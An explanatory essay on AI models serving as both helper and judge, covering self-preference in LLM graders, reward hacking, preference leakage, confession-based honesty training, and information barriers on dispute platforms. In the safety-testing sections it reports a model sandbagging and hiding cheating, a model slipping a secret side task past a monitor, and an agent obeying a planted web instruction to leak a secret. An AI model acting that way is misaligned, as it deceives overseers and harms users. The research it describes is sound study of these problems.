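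Part of that gain may not come from sharing a model. A CV polished by any good model could beat a clumsier one, so the comparison with people's own writing mixes general polish with a preference for the judge's own text. The comparison with other models' versions is a better guide to what an applicant gains by happening to use the employer's model. The shortlist figures don't isolate that gain, and the gaps would probably be smaller among applicants who all use some chatbot.

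Simple measures aimed at the judge's ability to recognise its own text cut the bias by more than half. This somewhat supports the idea that recognition contributes to the bias, although such measures could also change how a model reads a CV in general.

In hiring, a slight preference for one style of summary can decide a large share of the interview places. An employer with 500 applications and 20 interviews cares only about who is above the cut-off, where many candidates are nearly equal. Unlike the homeowner, who at least knows who her opponent is, a rejected applicant can't see the other CVs or find out which model wrote them.

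### Papers written or reviewed with AI

Scientific journals and conferences rely on peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before publication. Authors now write with language models and some reviewers use them too, so an author and a reviewer can easily end up using the same model on the same paper.

The best evidence from real decisions concerns the reviewers. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) studied reviews from ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. Using AI-text detection software, they estimated that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of the reviews with AI assistance. When an AI-assisted review and an unassisted review gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted review gave the higher score in 53.4% of pairs.

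Among papers near the acceptance threshold, those that received an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers that didn't. Latona and colleagues matched papers after the fact and did not assign reviews at random, so some other difference between the papers could have contributed to the gap.

The result also doesn't show that a model favoured its own writing, because nobody knew which papers had been written with which model. Models may rate all papers more generously than human reviewers do. That would be unfair to authors who had only human reviewers, but the unfairness would not depend on who had written the paper.

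*LLM-REVal* (2025) comes closer to the conflict of roles by simulating the whole process, with models both writing and reviewing papers. The model reviewers gave markedly higher scores to papers by models than to papers by people. The study attributes this partly to a bias toward the way models write and partly to a bias against critical statements, such as discussions of risk or fairness. An author could therefore raise a paper's score by cutting the paragraph on the method's dangers, even though this would make the paper worse.

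In peer review, a paper usually gets several reviewers, a protection that the building dispute lacks. This protection is weaker if two reviewers paste the paper into the same model, because the editor would then count one opinion twice.

### What the rules and rulings of 2026 leave out

Courts and lawmakers have mostly dealt with how much a human decision-maker may rely on AI. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* called it an open question how much automation the century-old US federal arbitration law allows.

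A Canadian decision has since gone further and set aside an award for overreliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes the decision as apparently novel and raises the question of how anyone would detect overreliance in an award without glaring mistakes such as invented cases. That would be difficult for the homeowner, who sees only the signed award. But the ruling concerns reliance on AI in reaching a decision, so an arbitrator who used AI sparingly and carefully could satisfy it even if the same model had drafted the builder's claim.

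India's Supreme Court published draft regulations on AI in courts on 3 June 2026. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* describes the 57 regulations as the most detailed attempt of this kind by any judiciary so far. They would make AI "strictly subservient to human judgment" and hold the human decision-maker solely accountable. A month later, the court condemned two company-law tribunals for relying on AI-generated material as if it were precedent.

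The draft contains very little about how parties and their lawyers use AI. Its main rule for them bars submitting AI output as an independent source of evidence without disclosing that AI produced it. The builder's claim is argument, so the rule would probably not cover it. Even where the rule applies, a party could comply without naming the model, and the judge would have no reason to notice that the court used the same one.

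The Kluwer Arbitration Blog gives a deeper reason why arbitrators shouldn't just copy these rules. A court can treat the judge, the registry and the computer system as one actor, but in arbitration the lawyers, the arbitrators and the institution use AI for different purposes and owe different duties. Separate rules for each of them would still miss the conflict of roles. The builder's assistant and the arbitrator's drafting tool may each be lawful, and the problem appears only when someone asks whether both use the same model.

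## Models that grade their own training and safety tests

An arbitration award settles one dispute, but when a model judges answers during training, its judgments change the weights of the model that will write the next answers, and that model may be the judge itself. Developers also use their models to grade the safety tests of related models, and a fault the grader misses can reach millions of users.

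### How a judge's scores change a model

During training on a judge's scores, a model receives a request, such as "draft a claim for late payment", and writes several answers. The judge scores each answer, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated model then repeats the process with the next request.

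Suppose the model writes two answers. One deserves a score of 0.7 but is in a style unfamiliar to the judge. The other deserves 0.6, but the judge adds 0.15 because it is in the judge's own style. The weaker answer wins with 0.75. The bonus wouldn't change the winner if the better answer led by more than 0.15, so it mostly causes errors when the answers are close in quality.

A narrow win can still have a large effect on the weights. A common training method called GRPO replaces each raw score with an "advantage", which in simplified form is:

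Advantage = (score − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

For scores of 0.75 and 0.70, the average is 0.725 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Scores of 0.95 and 0.45 would give the same two advantages. In a group of two, a lead of 0.05 that comes only from the style bonus therefore changes the weights as much as a real lead of 0.5.

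Suppose the model starts by using each style half the time, and each round of training multiplies the odds that it uses the judge's style by 1.5.

| Rounds of training | Answers in the judge's style | Average score from the judge | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.725 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 88% | 0.744 | 0.612 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.749 | 0.602 |

The scores rise while the answers get worse, so a developer who watches only the scores would think the training is working. If the judge uses the same weights that are being trained, training can also change which answers it favors. A bonus that grew from 0.15 to 0.25 would let the answer worth 0.6 score 0.85 and beat one worth 0.8.

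Models can also get worse during real training runs. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) rates models on a separate "gold" scale that works like a chess rating. One model, whose judge had been trained to reason before scoring, peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a model with an untrained version of the same judge had reached by that point. A model whose trained judge gave verdicts without reasoning peaked at 961. The judges were separate from the models they scored, so this wasn't self-preference. But the study found that the judge with the best accuracy on a fixed test need not be the best one to train against, which makes it hard to vet a judge in advance.

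### Models that supply their own rewards

Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, had a model criticise and revise its own answers using a list of principles. A model then chose between pairs of answers according to those principles, and its choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness. In 2024, researchers at Meta and New York University went further with self-rewarding language models, in which a model wrote answers, scored them, trained on its own preferences and repeated the process.

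Newer systems usually tie the model's judgments to something outside the model. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained its K2 model. Programs check K2's answers where they can, as in maths and coding. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 judges its own answers by comparing them in pairs, using rubrics. Some rubrics state the assistant's core values, some are meant to keep the model from gaming the reward, and human staff wrote others for particular kinds of request. K2 can weigh many of these rubrics against its "internal priors", so its own preferences can still affect its judgments.

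To keep the critic's judgments grounded, Moonshot continually updates it on tasks with checkable answers. If the critic prefers a program that fails its tests, training corrects it. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* credits the whole arrangement with improvements in areas such as creative writing and understanding what users want. The updates can only improve judgments of prose if what the critic learns from code carries over, and learning to reject a broken program may not teach it that it overrates a certain kind of poem.

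*AudioRSI* (2026), a method for training models that reason about sound, gives a formula for this kind of self-critique. The model writes K lines of reasoning, and a copy of it compares them in pairs. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0:

Self-critique reward = (points from all comparisons) / (K − 1)

In a group of four candidates, one that wins two comparisons and ties the third gets a reward of 2.5 / 3 ≈ 0.83. All the candidates come from the same model, so a judge's general preference for its own work can't decide which one wins. Nor can it give every candidate a high reward, because the rewards in a group always average 0.5. But the judge can still prefer the candidate with the most familiar wording.

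*AudioRSI* adds this reward, multiplied by a weight, to a reward for the checked final answer. If a right answer earned 1 and the weight were 0.2, even the best-argued wrong answer would get only 0.2. The critic's score would then mostly affect how answers with the same result rank against each other.

A model can also write the criteria used to grade it. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the model writes a rubric before it answers, and part of its reward depends on meeting that rubric. It could cheat by choosing trivial criteria, such as "the claim mentions the windows". The method therefore also rewards it for meeting an outside rubric.

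*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a closer merger of the two roles. For tasks that are hard to check, the Chinese developer DeepSeek dropped the separate reward model normally used in such training. Instead, the model being trained scores the answers itself using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. This reduces human work, but it also gives people fewer chances to correct a mistake that the model makes in both roles.

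### Writing and marking mathematical proofs

DeepSeek's earlier work on proofs shows in more detail how to keep such a system's judgments accurate. Training a model to reach the right final answer doesn't teach it to write valid proofs, because bad reasoning can also produce the right answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) that when a model wrote and assessed a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

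Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound but with small errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. But it could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the correct score of 0 while citing an error that wasn't there. So the researchers trained a "meta-verifier" on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports, to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. With this addition, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, and the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate.

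The proof writer then had to produce a proof and an assessment of it. Leaving out a check on format, its reward was:

Reward = 0.76 × P + 0.24 × (1 − |C − P|) × Q

P is the verifier's score for the proof, C is the score the writer claims for it, and Q is the quality of the writer's assessment according to meta-verification.

| What the writer produces | Reward |
|---|---|
| A flawed proof that it calls complete | 0 |
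| A flawed proof with an accurate account of the flaws | 0.24 |
| A proof with small gaps, accurately described | 0.62 |
| A complete proof, accurately described | 1.00 |

The model earns a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and a still higher one for fixing it. The final model can both write proofs and grade them. On the hardest problems, it wrote 64 candidate proofs, checked each 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Human experts judged that it fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90.

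People graded the proofs at first, but in the last two rounds of training an automated process supplied all the new labels. The verifier examined each proof many times, and a reported fault counted only if most of the meta-checks confirmed it. If no fault was confirmed, the process labelled the proof correct. Shao and colleagues found that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Still, 64 checks by one model are not independent, and if the model treats a false lemma as true, every check may pass it.

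On 91 in-house problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category, but DeepSeek's own verifier marked the proofs. Only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to score well with that verifier, so part of its lead may reflect how the verifier marks. DeepSeekMath-V2 also scored well ahead of most competitors on another set of 60 problems marked by humans, which suggests that much of the lead is real, though DeepSeek's own experts marked its entries, following the published guidelines.

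### When checking is easier than producing

Self-checking can work because some answers, like a completed sudoku, are much easier to check than to find. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones while its chance of producing a right answer grows by at most a constant factor.

A model with this advantage can improve by training on the answers it accepts. Suppose 40 of its 100 answers are right, and as a judge it accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It keeps 36 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so its new training set is 75% right. If it repeats its mistakes when judging and accepts 60% of the wrong answers, it keeps 36 of each, and the set is only 50% right. If it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the figure stays at 40%.

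A model's advantage at checking answers over producing them can disappear on factual questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an evaluation in which Qwen-2 showed no gap between the two abilities on one set of factual questions. The paper links this result to facts that the model's training data covered heavily, and does not conclude that factual questions never have a gap. It also cites work on other tasks in which models were better at producing answers than checking them, and a theory that repeated self-improvement makes the two abilities converge. If the theory is right, a self-rewarding model gradually loses the advantage it learns from. Shao and colleagues try to preserve that advantage by using more computing power for verification as the proof writer improves.

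Training a model to solve problems may not teach it to check solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen models on maths problems. In one version the models learned only to solve the problems, and in the other they learned only to judge whether their own solutions were right. The table shows how accurately each version then judged another model's solutions.

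| Model | Before training | After learning to solve | After learning to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The models trained only to check solutions also became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them. The 7B model trained to check averaged 38.4% on six maths tests, against 38.9% for the one trained to solve, and used about a quarter as many tokens. A program supplied the correct verdicts, and half of the solutions in each batch were wrong, so a model couldn't earn a good reward by approving everything. The contrast is much weaker for the largest of the three models, which gained almost as much from learning to solve. It may be weaker still in today's far larger models.

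*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) also rewards accurate criticism, from a model that critiques its own reasoning as it goes. After learning only from examples, the model marked 4% of its answers as wrong, when 29% were. Reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate critiques raised the share marked wrong to 21%. Even if all those marks were correct, the model still passed more than a quarter of its wrong answers. The researchers also tried using the step-by-step critiques as a training reward, but the version they tested brought no robust gains.

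### Judges that favour their students

Many developers train models on text that another model wrote. If the model that wrote the text later acts as a judge, it may favour a model trained on that text, even one it has never seen. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 requests, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged contests between the students. For each student, Li and colleagues calculated:

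Excess = (win rate before its own teacher − average win rate before both teachers) / (that average)

The preference leakage score is the average excess for the two students in a contest. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, its average is 50% and its excess is 10/50, or 20%. Gemini's student wins 60% when Gemini judges and 40% when GPT-4o judges, so its excess is also 20%, and the score is 20%.

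The table gives the scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral 7B as the student model.

| Who wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close sibling of the judge, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Because it measures how much two judges differ, this doesn't show that either judge was impartial. If both give higher marks to the same style, they could both overrate both students and the score would still be zero.

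The 23.6% comes from students that imitated the teacher's answers; the score was 5.2% when a student instead wrote two answers and learned from the teacher's choice between them. The second method is closer to the training loop in which a judge only scores, so a judge may pass on less of its taste through verdicts than through answers it writes. But these students learned from a single batch of verdicts, whereas a long training run collects them continually.

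Recognition is an unlikely explanation for the leakage, because the judges were about as accurate as chance at identifying their own students' answers. The students had clearly picked up distinctive habits, though, since a simple trained classifier could tell the three apart 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

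Li and colleagues also tested remedies by comparing GPT-4's verdicts with human ones. Without any remedy, GPT-4 erred in its students' favour more often than against them, by 17.8 percentage points. Neither telling it to avoid the bias nor paraphrasing the answers helped. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples cut the difference to 7.3 points. A developer could do the same, but would first need examples that reveal the judge's bias.

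### Confessing after the answer

Another way to keep one system in both roles is to have it report its own faults after it has answered. But a judge may mark the answer down for the confession. If a program that cheats its tests earns a reward of 1 when nobody notices and 0 when the model admits it, training teaches the model not to admit it. OpenAI researchers therefore trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer, and rewarded the confession's honesty regardless of how well the model had done the task. According to *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), these models rarely failed to report misbehaviour.

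Dietz and colleagues separate the two jobs further. Their "honest persona" is a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model answers. The software then switches them on and inserts a prompt for a review, which ends in "pass" or "fail". The user never sees the review, and the software deletes it before the conversation continues. Training the persona to be more candid therefore can't change the answers.

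The method was tested on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had deliberately trained to have odd habits and to deny them. For example, it might mention countries' populations where they weren't relevant, because it had learned that a fictional reward model gave such details high scores. An outsider has no way to know that such a detail comes from this training.

| Reviewer | Bad answers caught | Clean answers passed |
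|---|---|---|
| The altered model, without the honest persona | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The altered model, with the honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The 0% is a weak baseline, because the model's makers had trained it never to confess. The ordinary Llama, which caught fewer than half of the bad answers, is a more informative comparison. The honest persona therefore seems to use knowledge that only the altered model has. In this case, sharing weights with the writer helped the judge.

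These are the best results from several prompts, and Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once. Depending on its training data, a faster version that left the model's original internal states untouched either caught only 78.0% of the bad answers or passed only 78.0% of the clean ones. Half of the test answers were bad, so false alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where bad answers are presumably rarer. If 100 of 10,000 answers were bad, the best version would catch about 97 and wrongly flag about 465 clean ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

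Other studies of self-reports found less consistent results. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions about goals and training to an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and to a version with a hidden objective, and judged their answers too unreliable for real audits. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), which covers 14 models with implanted quirks, confession rates varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A control model with no implanted quirk also gave a specific, sinister-sounding false confession.

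*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested an existing method of training models to report on themselves. The method's results ranged from almost perfect to useless across seven hidden behaviours. A new method, which trains a separate reporter for each model, roughly halved the rate of false reports. A self-report of a fault is therefore a good reason to investigate but weak proof that the fault exists, and the absence of a report is little evidence that the model has no faults.

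Confessions fit the building dispute less well. If the assistant confessed to leaving the empty weeks out of the claim, and the homeowner read the confession, the assistant would have revealed the builder's secret.

### Grading the safety tests of a related model

AI developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities, risks and tests. The tests produce far more text than staff can read, so developers have other models, often their own, read it.

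Anthropic checks its models for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities to avoid extra restrictions. For Claude Mythos Preview, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,000 test transcripts and score each from 0 to 10 for signs of sandbagging or anything else that seemed worrying. A researcher then reviewed the 20 cases that scored above a low threshold. In one, Mythos Preview had found the answers to a task and deliberately submitted a less accurate result that would look less suspicious. Anthropic noted that the model was apparently trying to hide the cheating rather than to seem less capable.

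The company used the same arrangement for an earlier model. According to that model's card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 transcripts, and staff reviewed those it flagged and found no explicit sandbagging.

Reviewing the flagged cases corrects false alarms, but it can't reveal what the grader missed. If Sonnet and Mythos Preview share a blind spot, the evidence would be among the 980 or so unflagged transcripts. Reading a random sample of those would help, but if staff read 100 and found nothing, up to about 3% of the rest, or nearly 30 transcripts, could still be bad.

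Misses are easier to find when the experimenters know what the model did. Anthropic also told Mythos Preview to secretly complete a harmful side task while doing ordinary work, monitored by a system based on Claude Opus 4.6. The experimenters knew when it had completed the side task, so they could count how often it got past the monitor, which was roughly 4–5% of attempts in the most realistic setting. That count includes any misses caused by blind spots the two models share.

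Anthropic has also tested whether its models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it, according to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the Mythos Preview card. The difference was under 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and larger for the older Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.6, which graded the sandbagging transcripts, fell in between. The test measures the effect of naming Claude as the author, so it can't rule out that a grader prefers familiar text or shares the writer's mistakes.

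A more direct check uses another company's model. Anthropic measured political even-handedness with Claude as the grader, and its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a second round of grading by OpenAI's GPT-5 on 250 prompts. The graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic checked by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but didn't do what the user asked. Claude's stricter reading seems reasonable, but it also appears to have lowered a competitor's score, and Anthropic itself decided which grader was right.

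Outside readers have criticised these overlaps. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that most of the evaluators came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It says this makes some of the card's conclusions too confident but doesn't show that the model is unsafe. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* cites the Opus 4.6 card's admission that staff, short of time, used the model to debug its own evaluation software. A bug fix is easier to inspect than a verdict on a model's character, but a subtle error in that software could affect every result that depends on it. Another Anthropic card includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment.

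Anthropic also uses outside testers. Its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that tests by METR, an independent evaluator, were consistent with the company's own assessment. In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

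OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The summary of this result doesn't name the system that raised the flags, but the comparison depends on how well that system catches each model's misbehaviour. If each model misbehaved 200 times, and the grader caught half of Sol's cases but a quarter of Astra's, Sol would get 100 flags and Astra 50. This could happen if Astra had learned to satisfy a similar grader during training. OpenAI lists better grading during reinforcement learning among the reasons for Astra's improvement, so it would be useful to know how closely the training grader is related to the one that raised the flags.

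Changes in grading also complicate comparisons over time. OpenAI's safety report on the earlier model, *GPT-5.6*, warns that scores for older models may differ from those published at launch, partly because policies and graders change. Regrading the older models' answers with the new grader makes the comparison more consistent, but it may also favour the newest model if the grader is closely related to it.

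## Keeping the helper's information away from the judge

A platform that uses one model for both jobs can separate them with an information barrier, which keeps the helper's information from reaching the judge. In the builder's dispute, the judge needs the claim, the homeowner's letter and the attachments to both. It should not receive anything else from the builder's chat, such as abandoned drafts or the assistant's opinion of the case. The helper is a poor choice for selecting this material because it has access to the secret and has worked for one side. Ordinary software can do it by copying only the documents the parties have filed.

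### A fresh context

Starting the judge in a fresh context removes the builder's remark and the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when a judge rates work from earlier in its own conversation. But the judge still has the same weights as the helper, so it keeps the helper's habits and will repeat many of its mistakes.

*QED* (2026) describes a system for proving open mathematical problems. In its developers' experience, when the model wrote and checked a proof in the same session, it tended to accept its own flawed arguments. Separate calls to the same model kept the writer's reasoning away from the checker, but the checker still often missed subtle flaws. The developers give no error counts for either arrangement, so it is unclear how much the separation helped.

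A new chat can still contain stored notes. *PersistBench* cites extracted system prompts as evidence that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually add a fixed set of these notes at the start of every conversation. The simplest fix is to switch off the judge's stored memory, since judging requires little personalisation.

### Memory divided by audience

Some platforms will want the judge to remember a few things, such as a deadline it set in front of both parties. They then need a rule for which notes may enter its context. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes one for personal assistants that would also suit a dispute platform. The system stores each note with its audience, meaning the people who were present when it recorded the note. A note F may enter a conversation C only if:

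V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)

V(C) is the set of people who can see the conversation now, and Aud(F) is the note's audience. A note is admitted only if everyone in V(C) is also in Aud(F). Both parties will read the ruling, so the judge's conversation has two viewers. The remark about the crew is excluded because its audience is the builder alone, not the homeowner. The deadline is admitted because both parties were there when it came up. If the software can't tell who is present, it assumes everyone is and admits only public notes.

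The rule fails if the list of viewers is wrong. If a designer enters no viewers, reasoning that the judge deliberates alone, the rule would admit every note on the platform, because the empty set is a subset of every set. If the judge runs in the builder's account with only the builder listed, the rule would admit all his private notes. The platform has to list both parties as viewers before the judge starts work.

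In Liu's 79 synthetic test scenarios, no forbidden note entered a context. That mainly confirms that the software follows the rule, because the rule excludes such notes by construction. Merged summaries, such as a profile of the whole extension project, are hard to check because they may mix shared facts with private ones without recording where each came from. Liu's system withholds these summaries from everyone except the assistant's owner.

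A weaker approach leaves all the notes in the context and relies on the model to use only the suitable ones. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites the CIMemories benchmark, on which leading models had violation rates of up to 69% for personal details that didn't belong in a task. The paper tests whether sorting the same memories by subject reduces such leaks, but sorting alone still lets the model read every note. Liu similarly objects to filtering the answer afterwards, because the model has already read the forbidden note by then.

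### A fixed record

The judge should receive copies of the filed documents but should not be able to browse the project folder, where the helper may have left working notes, such as a schedule marked "no crew, weeks 4 to 6". Even notes that reveal nothing confidential can sway a verdict. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested eight models on finding security flaws in code, changing only the text around the code. The text affected how readily the models flagged code, but not how well they told flawed code from sound code. A helper's note that "the documents strongly support this claim" could likewise make a judge more willing to approve payment without making it more accurate.

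Removing the helper's information from what the judge sees seems to work better than warning the judge about it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites an experiment in which code comments falsely claimed that the code was safe. Showing the reviewing models the code without the comments protected them better than telling them to distrust the comments. The paper also cites a test of 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models, so the danger varies with the model and the comments.

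Summaries are harder to control. A platform might have the helper condense a long site diary for the judge. The helper would then choose what the judge learns about the three empty weeks, and could hide them or draw attention to them. Reading the summary for secrets can miss some leaks. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that private facts in a model's context can leave statistical traces in its routine answers, even when it never states them. Recovering the facts took software trained for the purpose, so a judge is unlikely to work out the crew's absence from such traces. Still, it is safer to have a fresh instance write any summary from the filed documents alone, and to let both parties correct it.

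Even a properly filed document can pass on the helper's mistakes. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a task in which a model had to rank documents by their similarity to a query and report the fifth, but got the ranking wrong. The verifier checked the answer against the model's own recorded run, assumed the run was correct, and gave the wrong answer a score of 0.9998. A stronger model used as the verifier declined to give a verdict. In the building dispute, the helper might prepare a table attributing each day of delay to a cause. The builder may file it, but the platform should label it as his argument, and the judge should count the days from the diary.

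### Access logs

A log can show afterwards what reached the judge. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version of such a log. Before any information derived from a user's data leaves a protected environment, the system must record its exact contents, the recipient and the reason. Summaries and search queries count as derived information. On a benchmark with frequent calls to outside services, this logging added 0.44% to the time per task.

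Leaks can be found in the log, but logging doesn't stop them. In one demonstration, a user gave an agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The agent followed an instruction planted on the café's page and sent the secret to an outside address. Its answer gave only the opening hours, but the log contained the outgoing message.

A dishonest provider could write to one log and show users another. Shiina and colleagues therefore have users check, before sharing anything, that the service is tied to a log with a particular cryptographic key. When users later read the records, they check that the records were signed with that key.

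This design would need two changes for a dispute. First, the platform would have to treat the judge as an outside recipient. The design counts information as disclosed only when the provider or a third party can see it, so it might not record a transfer from helper to judge inside the protected environment. Second, the homeowner would need a log of everything the judge received, because the builder could inspect the records of his own data, but she could not. If the barrier has worked, both parties will already know the case material in that log, so confidentiality is no reason to hide it from either of them.

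The provider may still want to hide its instructions to the model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that customers can't see what runs behind a model service, including hidden prompts. It proposes a proof that the provider ran the configuration it had committed to, while keeping those prompts secret. That would show the homeowner that nobody had swapped the model. But the hidden prompts could contain a saved note about the builder, so an auditor would have to read them on her behalf.

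### Deletion

Deleting the builder's chat before the judge starts prevents a later search or software fault from retrieving it. But notes taken from the chat and copies in shared files can survive. A log of exact contents may also preserve the secret that the platform meant to delete. The platform could encrypt those log entries so that only the builder can open them, and delete them once the deadline for challenging the ruling has passed.

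Deletion is much harder if the provider has trained a model on the chat. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify that certain data no longer influences a model, describes one approach that compares the model with another trained without the data. Training a second large model would cost too much for a $48,000 dispute, and keeping such chats out of training in the first place is far cheaper.

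Training can also weaken a barrier without using the builder's chat. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless-looking fine-tuning, such as training a model to be more helpful, can make it share stored private details in the wrong setting. In one example, a model brings up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A platform that relies on the model's discretion would have to retest it after every update, but it can avoid relying on that discretion by never giving the judge the private notes.

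### Separated staff in US agencies

Some US federal agencies investigate a company, bring a case against it and then decide the case. Section 554(d) of title 5 of the U.S. Code allows this but separates the staff. An employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not "participate or advise in the decision" in that case or a factually related one, as quoted in *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*. A law journal article, *Separation of Functions* (1984), says the rule is meant to protect the independence and objectivity of the decision. It notes that the restriction applies to staff below the agency's heads, so the same commissioners can still issue a complaint and rule on it.

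A rule for the federal housing department, in eCFR's *Separation of functions*, is closer to the builder's situation. It also excludes staff who performed "conciliatory" functions, so a person who tried to settle a case can't help decide it. The "factually related" part of these rules is useful too. If the assistant had also helped the builder pursue the window supplier, the judge shouldn't see notes from that matter either.

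A clear rule can still fail because of a badly configured database. The SEC (2023), which regulates US securities markets, reported that its own enforcement staff had been able to open memos from the lawyers who advise the commissioners on decisions. The information leaked from the judging side to the prosecuting side, the reverse of the builder's problem. Administrative staff collecting enforcement memos for their files did not notice that some came from the commissioners' advisers. They emailed many of the advisers' memos to colleagues, who uploaded them to a database open to all enforcement staff. Some details also appeared in weekly status reports for senior enforcement officials.

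The SEC identified 28 pending matters in which memos about the specific case had leaked, and 61 others covered only by more general leaked memos. Its reviewers interviewed more than 250 people and analysed over 25 million rows of access logs. In the 28 matters, they found no evidence that the leak had affected enforcement staff's filings or decisions. The SEC still dismissed 42 pending cases, as Insurance Journal's *SEC to Dismiss 42 Enforcement Cases After Internal Data Mishap* (2023) reported. The leak seems to have been unintentional. The memos spread through shared files and routine reports, which an AI platform also has.

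Two instances of one model can be separated more completely than two officials. Officials may talk over lunch, but one instance has no access to another's conversation unless software passes it on. However, the two instances share all their habits, whereas two agency lawyers who trained separately could read a notice clause differently. Section 554(d) has no remedy for shared habits, because no agency could assign a copy of its prosecutor to decide a case.

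Human officials can also help protect the barrier, as when a lawyer who opens the wrong memo stops reading and reports it. A model can't stop partway, because it processes everything in its context before it can flag a problem. If a note is unlabelled, the model may also be unable to tell that the information came from a private chat.

### Hearing a secret and then forgetting it

Schlegel and Sun (2025) use game theory in *Conditional Recall* to study what becomes possible when an AI agent, unlike a human mediator, can commit to forgetting a secret. They note that software could keep a hidden copy, so they propose using a trusted execution environment, hardware that runs a program while preventing even the machine's operator from reading or changing its data.

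Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, apply the idea to an inventor who must reveal an invention to sell it. The inventor's and the investor's AI agents negotiate inside the protected hardware. If they agree, the system releases the invention and the payment. If they don't, it deletes the whole session. Stephenson, who works at an investment firm, and his colleagues also ask when the company running the hardware would gain by stealing the secret. For a single company, the secret is safe if:

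(1 − p) × value of the secret ≤ p × penalty

Here p is the chance that someone detects the theft. If p is 10% and the penalty is $200,000, the secret is safe if it is worth up to about $22,200. The three empty weeks are a third of the builder's delay, so his secret might be worth $16,000 to the homeowner, and stealing it wouldn't pay. The weak point is p, which is hard to measure.

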